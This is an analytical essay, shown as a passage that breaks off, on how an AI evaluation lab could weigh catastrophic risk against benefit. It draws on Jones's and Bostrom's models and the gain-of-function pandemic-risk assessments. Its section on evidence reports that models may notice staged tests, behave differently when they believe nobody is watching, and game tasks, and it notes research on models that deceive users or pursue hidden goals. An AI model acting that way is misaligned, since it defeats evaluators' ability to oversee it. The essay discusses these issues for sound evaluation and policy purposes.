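# An Evaluation Lab to Weigh AI's Catastrophic Risks Against Its Benefits

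## What such a lab would do and which design choices matter

An AI evaluation lab is a standing body with its own technical staff that tests AI systems, gathers other evidence about them and publishes assessments. The systems that matter most come from a handful of developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable models. Some people worry about these models' catastrophic risk, which combines the probability and size of harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Others want the models sooner because of their expected benefit, the sum of AI's possible gains, each multiplied by its probability.

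Both groups could be right, since a model that speeds up drug research may also help somebody make a weapon. No AI body yet examines the evidence on both sides and weighs the risks against the benefits. Whether one could do so and be believed depends heavily on how its founders set it up.

### Assessing, weighing and deciding

People arguing about AI often treat three separate tasks as one. Assessing means estimating what is likely to happen, weighing means comparing the risks with the benefits to reach a judgement, and deciding means choosing what to do.

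A town might consider raising the speed limit on its main road. Its engineers estimate that the change would save each of 10,000 daily drivers two minutes and would kill one extra person every ten years. This estimate is an assessment, and better crash data could improve it. Over the ten years the drivers would gain about 1.2 million hours, which is more than one and a half lifetimes of 80 years, so someone who counts all hours alike should favour the higher limit. Many people would object. They don't think saving drivers two minutes each can make up for a death, however many drivers benefit, and the person who dies may be a pedestrian who gained nothing from the faster traffic. Better crash data would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides accept the engineers' estimate.

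The council then still has to decide what to do. It might accept that the benefits of faster traffic outweigh the harms but keep the old limit because it promised to. Or it might build a footbridge, which would change the balance of harms and benefits.

The same gap appears with AI. Write $p_i$ for the probability of each benefit and $b_i$ for its size, so that expected benefit is $\sum_i p_i b_i$. Write $q$ for the probability of a catastrophe and $L$ for the loss. The simplest way to weigh them is to ask whether

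$$\sum_i p_i b_i > qL.$$

Tests and other evidence can help estimate the probabilities and some physical facts about the outcomes. But comparing $b_i$ with $L$ requires a common unit, and choosing the unit is a value judgement. For example, $L$ could be many orders of magnitude larger if human extinction counts not only as about eight billion deaths but also as the loss of everyone who would have lived later. Multiplying $q$ by $L$ is also a value judgement, since some people think an irreversible loss deserves more weight than that product gives it.

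A benchmark of chatbots' effects on their users shows the problem on a small scale. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had a language model judge the results against 809 metrics, each describing a beneficial or a harmful behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They differed far more in avoiding harm (a spread of 38.6 points) than in being helpful (15.9 points), and their ranking changed with the weights used.

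Which model ranks higher can depend on how the lab weights helpfulness against avoiding harm. If one model scores 75 for helpfulness and 45 for avoiding harm, and another scores 65 for both, equal weights put the second ahead by 65 to 60. The first leads only if helpfulness makes up more than two thirds of the total. Testing the models on more conversations would make the four scores more precise but wouldn't settle which weights to use.

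ImpactBench also shows that assessing and weighing aren't fully separate, because somebody had to label each behaviour as good or bad before the scoring began. An evaluation lab can't keep values out of its assessments entirely, but it can say where they came in so that readers with other values can redo the calculation.

### What counts as evidence

Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Developers use the results to choose safeguards. For example, a company may make a model that is very capable at hacking or biology decline certain tasks for the general public, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The tests don't measure how many people would misuse a capability or how far they would get.

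Other tests look at behaviour in staged scenarios. For example, an evaluator might give an AI agent a task, access to some files and an opportunity to cheat. But the model may notice the staging. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from such results about behaviour outside the test settings. He doesn't dismiss the results, though, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not doing it for some very long-term goal beyond that task. Staged scenarios can therefore lower an estimate of risk as well as raise it.

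An incident is an event outside a planned test in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, unauthorised harm. No one can dismiss incidents as artificial, but they can't be scheduled, people dispute their causes, and the developer usually holds the logs. Those logs are part of another kind of evidence, internal developer data, which also includes training records, unpublished test results and the behaviour of unreleased models. This is probably the richest evidence, but outsiders see only what the developer shows them.

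Experts also make forecasts from trends, models of progress or their own judgement. Some forecasting is unavoidable for a catastrophe that has never happened, but a forecast can be no more reliable than its assumptions. Many predictions of explosive progress, for instance, assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development.

Evidence about benefits mostly comes from other sources. In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI Economic Indicators with three dashboards. One tracks employment through monthly payroll data, another tracks productivity and investment for signs of an AI-driven economic takeoff, and the third tracks how many workers and firms use AI. These dashboards measure the existing economy, while the case that AI poses catastrophic risks relies much more on tests and forecasts.

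A lab that accepted only observed outcomes as evidence would find some benefits, some ordinary harms and no catastrophes, so it would underweight catastrophic risk. If it accepted forecasts of catastrophe but not forecasts of cures, it would underweight the benefits instead.

### Who evaluates AI now

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, is best known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their users or pursue hidden goals. Redwood Research studies how humans might lose control of AI systems and how to prevent it. Transluce, another nonprofit, develops methods for examining what models do and why. Government institutes, notably in Britain and the United States, test advanced models with public money. Scientific panels, including one under the United Nations, summarise the research for governments.

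Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Nearly all of them assess only risk. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it means they can find that a model is less dangerous than people feared without having reason to examine whether withholding it would lead to deaths.

### Attempts at a wider remit

Among new research bodies, STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, comes closest to having a wider remit. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan announced the nonprofit in November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had already set out the outlook behind it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate, superintelligent species.

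The founders expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change slowly, and they think this slowness will hold back the transformation of society more than any shortage of capability. In their medical example, an enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years whatever a computer discovers. STABL accepts the sceptic's point but asks whether testing could go faster, for instance through computer simulation or reformed regulation. This matters for estimating expected benefit because the $p_i$ for a new cure depends on hospitals and regulators as well as on the model.

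The first of the research agenda's four directions is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Most existing tests use tasks where a computer can check the answer, and the founders see a growing gap between AI performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. Their project CRUX therefore gives AI agents long, messy tasks, including whole pieces of AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers the agents produced, and the team plans to repeat the exercise as models improve. If AI cannot yet do research unaided, the risk of imminent runaway self-improvement and the benefit of a century of scientific progress in a few years both look less likely.

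The second direction is defence. STABL argues that advanced AI will be widely available, including to people who want to misuse it, and that alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) can therefore only be part of the answer. It calls for better monitoring and control of AI systems, stronger protection for targets such as critical infrastructure, and above all resilience, which reduces the damage when defences fail. The plans also include measuring specific benefits and harms, studying labour market disruption and proposing institutional reforms.

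STABL intends to assess both risks and benefits, then recommend policies. Its founders have not described the step in between, a method for comparing a benefit with a catastrophe. They have also committed to a remedy, resilience, before the measurements exist. That need not bias the measurements, but someone who thinks the main danger is a misaligned superintelligence will want to know what finding would lead STABL to change its position. So far, STABL seems to have published little of its own besides the agenda.

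New York State has taken a different approach. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, which Governor Kathy Hochul launched the same week, brings together more than 80 scientists who stay at their home institutions. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a staff report at FingerLakes1, they will test the most advanced models, develop standards and pursue applications of AI in medicine and infrastructure. But building a medical application is different from estimating its benefits, and a centre that builds such applications gains a small interest in finding them valuable. The questions that CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists for the centre's tests all concern risk: whether systems are secure, whether someone can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous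 results or compromise privacy.

Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, a joint initiative with Theia Finance Labs, comes closer to weighing AI's risks against its benefits, at least by definition. It looks for thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs them. The team is still working out the thresholds, mainly for investors, and instability is a broader and milder harm than mass death. The group also offers a tool that turns an investor's answers to a set of questions into a draft statement of beliefs about AI. The values come from the user, which is one honest way to handle a question that evidence can't settle.

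### Five design choices

The first design choice is the mandate, which sets the questions the lab has to answer. STABL and the New York centre show how much a mandate to study benefits as well as risks differs from a mandate to say how the two compare.

A lab also needs rules on whether to admit unpublished company data, disputed incidents and forecasts as evidence, and it should set those rules before it knows which conclusion they favour.

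How the lab is funded and how its staff are appointed determine who works there and who can put pressure on them. The danger is capture, in which an assessor's questions, methods or findings shift towards the interests of those it assesses or depends on. Money is the most direct cause, but not the only one. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of the companies' products. According to NPR, METR also discloses that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

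Funders who already believe AI is dangerous could also capture such a lab. AVERI, an institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million at its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage presents those donors as insiders who want more accountability. A sceptic might say they already believe in the danger and are paying for someone to confirm it. The New York centre does not obviously depend on developers or on donors of this kind. SUNY (2026), the state university system, reports a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. The centre's recruits may still have worked for developers. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety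 consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

A lab's access and publication rights determine what it can examine and publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that window, but then got only four days. The voluntary AEF-1 standard, which several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The New York centre may have even less access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which excludes unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act will help somewhat from January 2027 by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks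 and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

There is no common rule on what evaluators' reports must include. A developer that can insist on redactions before publication can change what readers learn without changing the research itself. Brundage and more than 30 co-authors have proposed a scale of AI Assurance Levels that treats access as a matter of degree. According to The Decoder, Level 1 is roughly today's practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, and Level 4 would be solid enough to support an international treaty.

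The last choice is how to treat disagreement. If half of a lab's experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 20%, the average is about 10%, which none of them believes. The lab could publish both figures with the reasons for each, or have the two camps design a study together. Who the lab hires also matters. STABL criticizes research on recursive self-improvement for attracting mostly people who share the same contested assumptions.

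### What other fields can add

AI evaluation alone offers little evidence on whether these choices matter. The evaluators are new, they differ from one another in many ways at once, and nobody can yet check their judgements about catastrophe against actual outcomes. Regulators of pesticides, air pollution and dangerous viruses have faced similar problems for much longer. In some cases, two bodies assessed the same substance under different rules and disagreed. In Gujarat, researchers randomly varied how pollution auditors got their work and pay, then measured the pollution again themselves. Comparisons like these can show that a design choice changes findings, and sometimes by how much.

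Evidence from other fields can't show that the effect would be the same size for AI. A developer may alter or withdraw a model within months, so an assessor may be unable to repeat a test the way an inspector can take another sample from a chimney. The developer also owns the model and has much of the expertise needed to study it. Striking cases are a poor guide to how often assessors go wrong, because assessments that were right attract less research. The older evidence deserves a good deal of weight where the same mechanism plainly applies to AI, as when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. But no other field has a record that anyone could use to check an assessor's estimate of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe.

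## Charles Jones's calculation of how much extinction risk economic growth could justify

Economists can ask how high extinction risk would have to be before it outweighed AI's benefits, even though nobody can check an estimate of that risk against past extinctions. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, did this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a version of which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. His calculation has to measure prosperity and survival in the same unit, and much of the disagreement over his results stems from that unit.

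### The condition for using AI

Jones imagines a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone richer but might also kill everyone. Using AI for $T$ years beats not using it at all if

$$e^{-dT}\,u(c_0e^{gT}) > u(c_0).$$

Here $d$ is the yearly risk of extinction, so $e^{-dT}$ is the probability of surviving all $T$ years. An average person consumes $c_0$ today. AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate $g$, so survivors end up consuming $c_0e^{gT}$. The function $u$ gives the value of a year of life at a given level of consumption, and death has a value of zero. In this simple version, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep their new standard of living forever.

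Jones takes the value of $u(c_0)$ from existing estimates of the value of life. Economists value the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

He also needs to know how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it equals 1, $u$ is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When it equals 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so total value never exceeds a fixed limit.

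A simplified example, which is not one of Jones's own results, shows how much this matters. Set today's consumption to 1 and $u(c_0)$ to 6, and let AI multiply consumption by $e^4$, or about 55. With logarithmic utility, $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$, so a survivor's year is worth 10. If $q$ is the total risk of extinction, society breaks even when $(1-q) \times 10 = 6$, which gives

$$q = 1 - \frac{6}{10} = 40\%.$$

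With risk aversion of 2, $u(c) = 7 - 1/c$. A survivor's year is then worth only $7 - e^{-4}$, or about 6.98, and the break-even risk is

$$q = 1 - \frac{6}{7 - e^{-4}} \approx 14\%.$$

Suppose an evaluation lab proved that AI would make everyone 55 times richer but carried a 33% risk of extinction. Someone with logarithmic utility should go ahead, while someone with risk aversion of 2 should refuse. They already agree on every fact about the AI, so no further test of it could settle their disagreement.

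Economists try to estimate how risk-averse people are from behaviour such as saving and buying insurance. An estimate of 1.5, halfway between the two cases, would make the break-even risk in the example about 22%. But it's unclear whether an estimate based on such behaviour is much use for judging a gamble with everyone's life. A government could also reasonably choose to be more cautious on the public's behalf than people are for themselves.

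### Jones's own thresholds

The example gives the highest risk at which using AI is no worse than doing nothing. Jones asks a slightly different question, which is when a society that has started using AI should stop. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction $g$. It also brings a probability $d$ of losing everything, and he writes $v(c)$ for the value of a year of life as a multiple of consumption. Society should therefore continue as long as

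$$d \cdot v(c) \le g.$$

The value $v(c)$ starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, so at some point the risk stops being worth it.

To give AI the benefit of the doubt, Jones assumes that it makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, society should stop using AI once $v(c)$ reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer, and the total extinction risk over that period is about 33%. With risk aversion of 2, it happens after only 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer, and the total risk is 4%.

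If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, because the expected loss in the first year would be 2% times 6, or 12%, and the gain only 10%. This holds for both kinds of people, so a lab that could show the risk was 2% and not 1% would change both their answers. Nobody has a test that precise, and Jones calls the two figures "completely made up".

He then builds a richer model in which consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI, and all the extinction risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case. Infinite consumption stands for a singularity, in which growth accelerates without limit.

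| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

It may seem odd that someone with risk aversion of 2 would accept only a 7.1% risk for infinite wealth but a 29% risk for longer lives. The reason is easier to see in the formula. For risk aversion of 2, welfare in Jones's model is proportional to

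$$\frac{7}{0.01+m} - \frac{1}{0.01+m+g},$$

where $m$ is the death rate and 0.01 is the rate at which the model discounts the future. The first term is what life would be worth with unlimited consumption, and the second is what people lose because their consumption is limited. Without AI these come to 350 and 25, so welfare is 325. Growth of 10% shrinks the loss to about 8, and infinite consumption removes it entirely, but neither can push welfare above 350. Halving the death rate raises the first term itself to 467. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so gains in one can offset the other without running into the ceiling.

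If a lab announced that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, it would in effect be picking a row of this table, though tests and other evidence can only help to pick the column. The lab could instead publish its findings for several rows and let readers find the one that fits them, which would not be the same for everyone. Jones points out that very poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they may reasonably accept a gamble that richer people would refuse.

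### Paying to make AI safer

Both models treat the risk as fixed. Jones (2025) later asks how much society should pay to reduce it, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* According to Gilson (2026), a writer at Stanford's business school, the dangers Jones considers are that someone uses AI to make something like a supervirus, or that a superintelligence wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice.

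If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, if the spending works well enough. In most versions of Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

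This is consistent with his earlier paper, because someone who would accept a 30% risk for the sake of growth should still want to cut it to 20% if the cost is low.

The $10 million figure is a weak point, because economists get such values from how people trade money against small risks, and nobody could pay more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk in that same year. Still, Shulman and Thornley also make a case for much more spending, arguing in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports it. They warn against justifying the spending by the value of the far future, because that argument would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which a democratic government cannot ask for.

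An evaluation lab may be better suited to helping decide how much to spend on AI safety than whether to stop AI development. The right amount depends heavily on whether safety measures reduce the risk, which a lab can partly test. For example, it can compare how often people get dangerous help from a model with and without a particular safeguard.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many people were therefore surprised when he argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that even a very high risk could be worth taking. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence on our side could cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

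His simplest calculation counts only years of life for people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability $x$ of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

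Bostrom doesn't conclude that we should launch immediately. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Let $p_0$ be the risk from launching today and $r$ the rate at which safety work reduces it. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

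or zero if the formula gives a negative number. When the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. When it starts at 50%, the delay is more than nine years. Very fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary, and very slow progress often makes it pointless.

The best time to launch also depends on a person's values. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year. Someone who cares equally about all future years should launch at once, someone who discounts the future by 1.5% a year should wait three years, and someone who discounts it by 3% should wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the person with the 3% discount rate should also launch at once.

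Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach a system capable of superintelligence quickly and then deploy it slowly. He expects a pause to be most useful after they have such a system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In most of his scenarios this pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

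He also models safety tests in which a system with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% chance passes eight times in ten. One pass is therefore weak evidence of which system you have, though repeated failures would reveal a very dangerous one. With such tests, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a rule, such as launching after good results and waiting after bad ones. Even these crude tests improve the expected outcome, but only if whoever decides on the launch will act on the results. In this model, a lab that publishes accurate findings therefore adds nothing if the developer is already committed to a launch date.

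Bostrom also worries that a pause could shift work to less scrupulous developers, that governments could exempt their militaries, or that a temporary ban could become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

### Future generations, consent and delay

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects most to Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Bostrom emphasised the loss of later generations in his earlier work. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only people alive today is correct. Haggstrom anticipated such an answer and doesn't accept it, because Bostrom chose which calculation to publish first and policymakers may take it literally.

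Counting only existing people has strange results even for them. Bostrom notes that $x$ could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His rule would then justify killing 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live 1,400 years, because the average rises from 40 years to 56. Very few people would agree to this. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in his own model, which treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the death of a tenth of the population. Many people think it is worse, and he says that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

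How much people care about future generations is less clear. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that nearly any politician would call the end of humanity catastrophic, even if everyone now alive lived out a happy life. Another pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that most people put themselves and their living relatives first. An evaluation lab could survey the public, but the results wouldn't prove that most people's values are right.

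Counting future people doesn't always lower the acceptable risk, either. In a forum discussion titled *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a commenter complained that Jones ignores the long-run future and so overvalues options that risk extinction. The complaint is only partly fair. Jones leaves out digital people and the settlement of space, but he does try putting more weight on the future. For someone with risk aversion of 2 who is offered infinite consumption, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same weighting raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result partly reflects his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births, he finds that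 doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent, which Haggstrom calls elitist. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Better estimates can't answer this objection, just as a surgeon who is right that an operation would extend your life still needs your permission. Consent is therefore part of deciding whether to go ahead, not part of weighing the risks against the benefits. A lab that found the benefits larger would not have shown that anyone was entitled to build superintelligence.

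Delay, by contrast, does change the calculation. Jones mentions that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be best, but his model doesn't include this option. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses and economic growth that doesn't come from AI. If the economy would grow well without AI, the case for taking a high risk gets weaker. Houlden later found an error in the code behind his results on pausing, and the corrected code showed that some pauses were worthwhile. A lab that published such models would need to release its code, since a mistake like this can reverse the advice.

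Waiting to deploy AI is risky even for people who care mostly about the far future, because nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed these dangers against the risk of deploying AI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. But Bostrom concedes that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, people alive today could reasonably wait much longer.

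### Extreme outcomes

Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, raised a more general problem with such calculations in 2009. Expected loss is a sum over possible outcomes, and the worst losses are usually so unlikely that they add little to it. But if the probability only halves each time the loss doubles, every doubling adds the same amount, so the sum grows without limit and the most likely outcomes hardly affect it. Weitzman argued that we can't rule this out for unprecedented disasters, because we have too little data to know how quickly the probabilities fall as the losses grow. A low estimate may also rest on a faulty calculation.

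Jones avoids an infinite loss because he gives extinction a value of zero, so a person can lose at most 6. But he considers only extinction and success. A lab would also have to consider disasters that leave survivors in poverty, and his formula gives implausible values for those. With risk aversion of 2, a year of life at one fiftieth of today's American consumption is worth $7 - 50 = -43$, far worse than being dead. Jones notes that the poorest countries are at about that level today, and that most people in history lived little better. It's hard to believe that nearly all of them would have been better off dead. Economists fitted the formula to rich Americans, so it isn't much use for valuing life in extreme deprivation.

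The same difficulty can make extreme benefits dominate. With logarithmic utility, infinite consumption has infinite value, so any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers utility with a ceiling. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied to Weitzman that infinite losses also appear only under special assumptions about probabilities and preferences. I think a lab should show how its answer changes when it varies the probability of the most extreme outcomes, and say so when one of them produces most of the result.

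### How large the benefits might be

Estimates of AI's economic benefits also differ widely. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs suggested in 2023 that it could raise world GDP by 7% over a similar period. The 10% annual growth that Jones assumes would raise consumption by about 172% over ten years.

Putting these gains into the simple condition from the start, as if each went fully into consumption, gives the following break-even risks.

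| Gain over ten years | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 172% | 14% | 9.5% |

The two columns are almost identical for small gains, because how people value enormous wealth matters only if AI makes them that rich. Within this range, the size of the benefit matters far more than risk aversion, so a lab that estimated the benefit more precisely could settle some disagreements that seem to be about values.

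It would have to weigh the risks and benefits of the same kind of AI, though. Acemoglu's estimate is about AI taking over some existing tasks, while most fears of extinction are about much more capable systems. Jones thinks AI is most likely to be dangerous in the same scenarios where it brings huge gains. Comparing the risks of superintelligence with the benefits of an office assistant would make AI look worse than it is, and the reverse would make it look better.

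Even existing benefits can be hard to measure. Suppose AI lets programmers write twice as much code, but companies release only 10% more software and people download no more than before. A lab would report a 100% gain if it counted code, a 10% gain if it counted releases, and no gain if it counted downloads. The gap might narrow as companies learned to test and sell software faster, but a large gain in one task is poor evidence of an equally large gain for the public.

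There is even less evidence about longer lives. In Jones's calculation, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29% for someone with risk aversion of 2. Bostrom's figure of 97% depends on a far larger fall in the death rate. Neither estimates how likely such a fall is, and Bostrom expects AI short of superintelligence to reduce deaths only slowly, partly because of clinical trials.

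## The American risk and benefit assessment of gain-of-function research

Jones made up the extinction risks in his calculation, and Bostrom tried a range of them. The US government once tried to get such numbers from evidence, in the closest precedent for the work of an AI evaluation lab. It hired a contractor to assess both the benefits of certain virus experiments and whether they could start a pandemic.

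Gain-of-function research gives a virus a new ability, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Scientists do it to learn which natural viruses might start a pandemic, so that governments can watch for them and prepare vaccines. But an altered virus could escape by accident, or somebody could release it on purpose.

### The funding pause and the division of labour

The argument began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper on altering bird flu so that it could infect mammals. The journals asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers before publication, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. This board of up to 25 outside experts advises the US government on research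 that people could misuse. In January 2012 the two scientists and 37 colleagues defended the work but agreed to pause it for 60 days, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The pause lasted a year.

In October 2014 the government announced its own pause on new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby supported the pause and stressed how narrow it was. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they counted more than 250 active federal projects on these viruses, of which the pause affected 18.

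The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, then commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits and the philosopher Michael Selgelid to analyse the ethics. NSABB advised on the design of Gryphon's assessment and later recommended a policy. It unanimously approved its framework for the assessment in May 2015, well before there were any results (NSABB, 2015).

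Gryphon therefore assessed the risks and benefits and the government made the decisions, but nobody had a clear duty to weigh the risks against the benefits. Selgelid came closest to doing this in *Gain-of-Function Research*, which offers a way to place any study on a spectrum from the most to the least ethically acceptable. He doesn't give a formula for how much risk a particular benefit could justify.

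NIH was also an awkward choice of client, because it had funded the experiments that Gryphon was assessing. Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked that people without a personal stake in the outcome direct the assessment. Unlike an AI developer that pays for an evaluation of its own model, NIH had no profits to protect, and it had good reason to fear being blamed for a pandemic. Still, a critic of the research could reasonably have wanted a different client.

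### Two estimates 40 million times apart

Before Gryphon began its work, both sides of the dispute published their own estimates. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident records for American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Workers in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had caught four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, which is about 0.2% per laboratory each year. Simulations and simpler models suggested that one infection with a transmissible flu virus had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading around the world. Multiplying the two gives

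$$0.002 \times 0.05 = 0.0001 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.002 \times 0.6 = 0.0012.$$

They concluded that each laboratory doing this work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. They expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, allowing for how many people such a pandemic might infect and kill. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it could be too high or too low. For example, the best laboratories are safer than average, but laboratories in some other countries may be less safe than American ones.

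Fouchier replied in January 2015, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, with an estimate for his own facility in Rotterdam. He calculated that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. Both ends of his range are about 40 million times lower than the corresponding ends of Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

Fouchier used the same accident records, so the gap comes almost entirely from what he did with them.

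| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts fewer than one infection, not four, because none of the four involved a virus | 4 | Accident records |
| Counts his 10 workers, not the average laboratory's 34 | 3.4 | Accident records |
| Better equipment, training and procedures | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of workers | 2.9 | Studies of ordinary flu vaccines |
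| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients |
| Less virus shed by vaccinated and treated workers | 100 | Assumption, with some supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts cut to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not to people | 2 | Assumption, based on ferret experiments |

The two factors of 100 matter most. Without them his figure would be once in 3.3 million years.

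Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) rejected most of these steps in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the true rate is below one in 2,044. By the usual statistical rule, if there are no events in $n$ years, the yearly rate could still be as high as $3/n$. Here that is about 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% they started with. The 2,044 laboratory-years also include work on bacteria, so there were fewer years of work on viruses, and the upper limit is higher still.

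They also argued that Fouchier had counted some safeguards twice. Many of the workers in the accident records were already vaccinated or got prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflects those protections. On the evidence they cited, vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

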